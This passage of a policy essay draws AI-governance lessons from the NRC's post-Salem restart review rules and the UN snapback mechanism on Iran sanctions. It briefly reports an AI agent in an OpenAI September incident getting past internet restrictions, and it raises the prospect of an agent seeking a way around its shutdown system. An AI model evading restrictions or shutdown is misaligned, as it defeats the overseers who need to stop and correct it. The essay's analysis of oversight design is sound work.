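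In July the regulator applied the lesson to other American plants. The first requirement in NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) was for reviews after a shutdown. Plants needed procedures and records that would let staff determine, before restarting a reactor, why it had stopped and whether its safety equipment had worked properly.

AI companies could adopt this rule with little effort by checking, whenever an employee stops a training run by hand, whether the automatic stop would have worked without her. Otherwise, her prompt action may hide a fault that matters when she is not there to act. American stock exchanges already test their circuit breakers four times a year, and a 2022 release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out a requirement that they analyse any halt and report on it to the SEC.

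Salem also supports having an outsider approve the restart, because the plant's staff had reviewed the first shutdown and missed the fault. OpenAI does not appear to have needed outside approval when it resumed training in October 2026. But the nuclear regulator could draw on long experience with reactors of similar design, while an outside body reviewing a new AI model would probably depend more on the developer's explanation.

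A reactor's shutdown system may fail because of wear or poor maintenance, but an AI agent, unlike a reactor, might look for a way around its shutdown system. The agent in OpenAI's September incident got past the company's internet restrictions, so a routine test with a cooperative model would not be enough to show that a stop is reliable.

### Iran and the reversed vote

The Security Council normally needs nine votes from its fifteen members to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. When the Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme, Western governments wanted a way to restore them that Russia or China could not block.

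The solution was a mechanism called snapback. As UN News (2025) explains, any party to the nuclear deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions would return automatically. A permanent member's veto, which could normally only block sanctions, could therefore bring them back.

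France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in late August 2025. South Korea held the Council's presidency in September, so it had to put forward the resolution to continue sanctions relief, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Only four members voted for it on 19 September, and South Korea abstained. A week later, China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which was rejected with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions, according to Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported.

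Under the usual procedure, the sanctions would almost certainly have stayed off, because Russia or China would have vetoed a resolution to impose them. Reversing the default changed the outcome even though the fifteen governments' opinions stayed the same. A company's board could use the same design by making a release expire after 30 days unless directors voted to continue it.

The automatic part began only after three governments had decided that Iran was in serious breach, and the dispute was then about whether they had followed the proper steps. Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported the objection that they had bypassed a 35-day procedure for resolving disputes. Britain's representative told the Council that it had fulfilled the necessary steps, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting. An AI company that makes its response automatic should expect similar disputes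 about who may declare that a threshold has been crossed, and would do well to settle this in advance.

The deadline may also have influenced the decision. The 2015 resolution and the power to restore the sanctions were both due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the three governments had a reason to act before then, even if they would have preferred to keep negotiating. Lifting the sanctions again would require a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so the mechanism made sanctions much easier to restore than to end.

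The governments that triggered the snapback were independent of Iran. At an AI company, the people most likely to notice a breach are usually employees, who could lose their jobs for reporting it. Outside evaluators would be in a better position to act if they had the power to start a similar countdown.
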